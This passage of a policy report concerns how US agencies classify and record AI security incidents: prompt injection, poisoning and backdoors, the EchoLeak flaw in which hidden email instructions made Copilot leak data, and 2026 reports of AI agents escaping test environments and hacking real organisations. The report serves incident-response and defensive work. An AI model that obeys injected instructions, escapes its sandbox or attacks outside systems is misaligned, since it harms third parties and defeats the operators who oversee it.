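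Attacks on AI don't fit those four types well. Prompt injection tricks a model rather than a person, so it isn't quite social engineering. An attacker can poison a model by posting doctored pictures on a public website where developers will collect them, which takes neither malware nor a break-in. If two victims receive prompt injection emails from the same attacker, and one ticks "social engineering" while the other ticks "hacking techniques", CISA's analysts could miss the connection.

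A few extra fields would help in incident reports. In this hypothetical record, a civilian agency uses a model to screen claims for fraud, and the model starts passing every claim that contains a certain phrase.

| Field | First day | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an adversary? | Not yet known | Yes |
| What did the event affect? | The screening model | The model and a supplier's training data |
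| Effect | 40 wrong decisions | 310 wrong decisions |
| Technique | Blank | Poisoning |
| When did staff first believe it was an incident? | 2 March, 10:00 | 2 March, 10:00 |
| Who leads? | The agency that owns the model | The FBI for the investigation, CISA for help with repairs |
| Vocabulary version | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The time when a company first believed an incident had occurred matters because the 72-hour reporting deadline in CISA's pending rule for infrastructure companies would start then. For a backdoor, that could be months after the attack. Companies would also have to report a ransom within 24 hours of paying it. Mascellino noted that CISA didn't mention in its announcement whether companies would use the new form under that rule.

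The threshold for reporting should be separate from the definition of an incident, so that agencies can change who must report without changing what they count. The threshold will probably differ between agencies. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a single incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. A shared form could at least let the utility enter the facts once.

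A 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, divided the lead roles in responding to significant cyber incidents. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads the investigation, Homeland Security leads help for victims, and ODNI leads intelligence support. This division is less useful when nobody knows whether there was an attacker. One solution would be for the system's owner to lead until the agencies record a handover. Otherwise, an analyst who changes the report's answer on whether there was an attacker from "not yet known" to "yes" might assume that the FBI has taken the case when nobody has called the FBI.

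### The 2025 playbook

CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other governments. In this voluntary playbook, CISA asks organisations that build or use AI to report suspicious activity and newly found vulnerabilities. It also asks them to describe what happened in an incident and which systems it affected.

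Reports go to CISA, which analyses them and can pass information to other federal agencies, companies and foreign partners. Senders can use the Traffic Light Protocol to limit who sees their information, with labels that run from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone.

Companies' willingness to report depends partly on a 2015 law that protects them when they share threat information. That law is due to expire. The playbook could remain in place afterwards, but a company's lawyers might then advise against using it.

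*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, includes the playbook's definition of an incident. The definition covers any occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, as well as harm to information on that system or to any other system "enabled and/or created by the AI system".

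Those last words are ambiguous. It is unclear, for example, whether an AI assistant that can open a payroll database "enables" that database. "Created" could be even broader. If a company uses a language model to write its booking software and a criminal breaks in a year later through an ordinary flaw, a literal reading would make the break-in an AI incident, although no AI was running at the time. As AI writes more software, this reading would cover more and more ordinary hacking.

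The definition also doesn't specify whether an incident needs an adversary, although Raunak and Cihon use it for a category called "AI under attack", which they describe as adversarial compromise. If an employee strayed into a training database without permission and accidentally corrupted it, the incident might meet the definition without fitting the category.

The slides' second category, "misuse or malfunction", covers harm that AI causes through use or failure. Copying a model can fall into either category. The slides list "model theft" as an attack, but they classify a threat actor's use of distillation to make an uncensored model as misuse. Two analysts could therefore file the same distillation campaign under different headings.

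No revised edition of the playbook seems to have appeared. NIST staff were still using its definition 16 months after publication, though that doesn't show how many companies still send reports under it. In November 2026, NIST announced that it plans to update its general guidance on cybersecurity incidents. The update would be a good occasion to settle how to use "enabled" and "created".

### When an AI agent misbehaves without an attacker

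In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). The government responded in October with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a list of ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

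The agencies' term "control incident" covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. They call an event a "near-miss" if it didn't become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. The playbook, however, counts an occurrence that "imminently" jeopardises a system as an incident. If an agent tries to break into another company's server and a firewall stops it, that could be a near-miss under the October practices and an incident under the playbook, even though CISA helped write both.

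Three of the ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The practices are voluntary, so they create no new duty to tell anyone. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise companies to set up a way for outsiders to report problems, which makes sense because the victim of an escaped agent may notice it before the developer does.

Totals from different developers will be hard to compare because each developer sets its own criteria and severity scores. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. Johnson reported that many researchers at the companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred over the summer. The number that would count as control incidents depends heavily on what "significant" means.

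The best case for classing an agent that misbehaves without an attacker as adversarial AI is that the defences are much the same. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to "locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and to restrict their access and network connections, much as they would for an intruder. An agent that works around its operator's controls also behaves rather like an adversary, whatever the cause, and investigators may need weeks to rule out an attacker.

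But the response differs once the cause is clear. If there was an attacker, agencies can warn other targets, look for the culprit and perhaps prosecute. If there wasn't, the developer mainly has to contain the agent and find out why it acted as it did. The agencies' definition also separates the two, since it excludes actions that an adversary directed. It therefore seems better to record control incidents in the same log, with "no" in the adversary field, but leave them out of totals for adversarial AI.

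Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents need to be in the same log because one escape can produce a report of each. If an AI agent escapes and hacks a company, the agent's developer would report a control incident and the hacked company would report a cybersecurity incident. Analysts should link the two reports with a shared number, or the log will show them as unconnected events.

### Why model flaws fit poorly into vulnerability catalogues

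Incident records often refer to a vulnerability, which is usually identified by its CVE-ID. CVE-IDs work best when a flaw belongs to a particular product, the maker can repair it, and customers can install the repair. Spring and colleagues found in 2020 that machine learning fits all three conditions poorly. The flaw in the Carnegie Mellon warning affected a class of classifiers, regardless of who made them, so there was no single product to list or maker to ask for a patch.

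Repairs are also less certain than for ordinary software, which a programmer can often fix by changing a few lines of code. A model's behaviour comes from its training data and training method together, so the developer may have to retrain it, which costs money and can make it less accurate on normal inputs. Musser and colleagues made a similar point in 2023. Because adapted copies of a model can have different weaknesses, "version 2 is affected" may be true for only some customers.

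Since then, the catalogues have become better at handling flaws in AI products. In June 2025, for example, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, an entry for a flaw in its Copilot assistant that researchers had named EchoLeak. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and get the assistant to leak data without the victim clicking on anything. The flaw suited a catalogue entry because it affected one product from one maker, and Microsoft could repair the service itself. MITRE's separate list of weakness types also gained an entry in late 2024 for software that fails to separate untrusted text from a language model's instructions.

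The older problem remains for flaws in a model rather than a product. Microsoft could close the path that EchoLeak used, but language models in general can still confuse instructions with data. An incident form should therefore have one box for a CVE-ID and another for the exact model, its version and the date of the event. Staff could then look for related cases even when a flaw has no CVE-ID. CISA already links malicious files to incident reports. Victims submit a report first, then use its incident number to link the file to it, Pogorelec explained. Agencies could link poisoned data sets to reports in the same way.

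### A crosswalk entry for "poisoning"

The earlier crosswalk rows compared only two vocabularies. A full entry also needs the edition of each source and the cases on which the bodies differ. The entry below covers poisoning. Neither the playbook's definition of an incident nor the Joint Chiefs' doctrine mentions poisoning by name, so the rows for those two sources show where a case would probably go.

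| Body and edition | Nearest term | How well it matches | Cases that another body would treat differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, taxonomy of 2025 | "Data poisoning" and "model poisoning" | Starting point | Includes tests that the owner has authorised; excludes accidents |
| CISA, playbook of 2025 | An incident that affects an AI system | In part: covers many other attacks too | Excludes authorised tests; may include accidents |
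| Defense Department, doctrine of 2018 | "Exploitation" or "attack", depending on the effect | In part: two terms for one technique | Excludes an unused backdoor from "attack"; unclear on tampering outside cyberspace |

The last column is the most useful one for counting cases. Suppose one year's log contains 20 backdoors. Outsiders planted 12, five of which have been triggered and stopped a model from working, and red teams planted the other eight with permission. A search for poisoning in NIST's sense returns all 20. CISA would count 12, and a military officer counting only attacks would report five. A reader can work out from the entry why the three figures differ.

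Some cases remain unclear even with the table. An attacker might paint misleading signs along a road because a developer's cars collect training pictures there. The signs end up in the training data, so NIST's term probably applies, but doctrine is unclear because the painting takes place outside cyberspace. Another attacker might plant bad data just to make an agent unreliable, and the agent might then delete a database the attacker had never heard of. The attacker didn't direct the deletion but did cause it, so it could arguably still be a control incident. Agencies should add each of these cases to the entry when they decide it, with the date.

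### Owners, versions and retired terms

Every entry needs an owner, preferably a post rather than a person, since people leave. Without one, an entry can go out of date, like the A2IWG's event website, which still lists its chair as "TBD". NIST could own the terms for techniques and CISA the questions on the form, as long as one of them publishes the combined list.

The list should carry the date of its next review, with reviews perhaps once a year and within two months of each new edition of NIST's taxonomy. If the owner misses the date, the old terms should stay in force with a visible note that the review is late. If the terms expired automatically, analysts would have no agreed vocabulary, much as the expiry of the 2015 law threatened to leave companies without protection.

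The agencies can number each version of the terms so that readers know whether a change affects the figures. A new spelling or a clearer example might turn version 1.0 into 1.1. A change that moves any record into or out of a class would produce version 2.0. The agencies could relabel a sample of old records under the new wording to find out which kind of change they have made.

When a change does move records, analysts should count one year under both the old and new versions. Suppose the log contains 120 attacks in 2027 under version 1 and 150 under version 2, and then 165 in 2028 under version 2. Comparing 165 with 120 would give a rise of 38 per cent, whereas comparing the two version 2 counts gives a rise of 10 per cent.

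Replacing "AI" with "SI" would be a minor change by this test, but it can still cause a search to miss records. The opening slides of the NIST workshop in May 2026 used the title "AI Incident Management". By November, the report on the workshop used "SI Incident Management", according to NIST. The vocabulary should list each old name as a synonym, so that a search for either name finds records under both.

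Agencies also need a way to retire terms, and NIST's practice with drafts is a good model. NIST withdrew the draft of *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2024) in April 2025, but people can still read it. A notice on the front gives the withdrawal date and identifies the final version. A retired term could likewise keep its definition, with a date and a pointer to its successor, and nobody should reuse its code for something else.

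Splitting a term is harder than merging two. When agencies merge terms, they can move every old record to the new one. But if they split "poisoning" into "data poisoning" and "model poisoning", software could not determine which of them an old record described. Analysts would have to reread the file or keep the old label, and keeping it is better than guessing.

### Signs of failure

A vocabulary can fail while everyone still appears to be using it. These signs would show up in the log or in published figures.

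| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "Other" and free-text boxes fill up | The form has no entry for a common event | Whether the same event keeps recurring in the text |
| Two agencies publish different totals from one log | They used different versions or counted different classes | The version and search settings behind each total |
| "Not yet known" stays in old records | Nobody updates a record after the first report | How many records are more than 90 days old |
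| One code covers nearly every case | Analysts pick the default to save time | Whether a second analyst chooses the same code |
| Offices keep their own spreadsheets | The form leaves out something they need | Which columns they have added |

None of these proves that a definition is bad. If "other" rises from 15 reports to 60 in a year, someone should read all 60. If 45 describe the same new attack, the vocabulary needs a term for it. If those 45 instead describe ordinary prompt injections, the vocabulary already has a term, but people can't find it or don't understand it, and adding another would make matters worse.

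Matching totals can mislead too, because one agency may copy another's labels. The agencies could check by repeating the blind test each year on a few dozen recent reports and comparing kappa for each term with the previous year's. They should include some reports from people who joined after the vocabulary came out, since those people have only the written definitions to go by.
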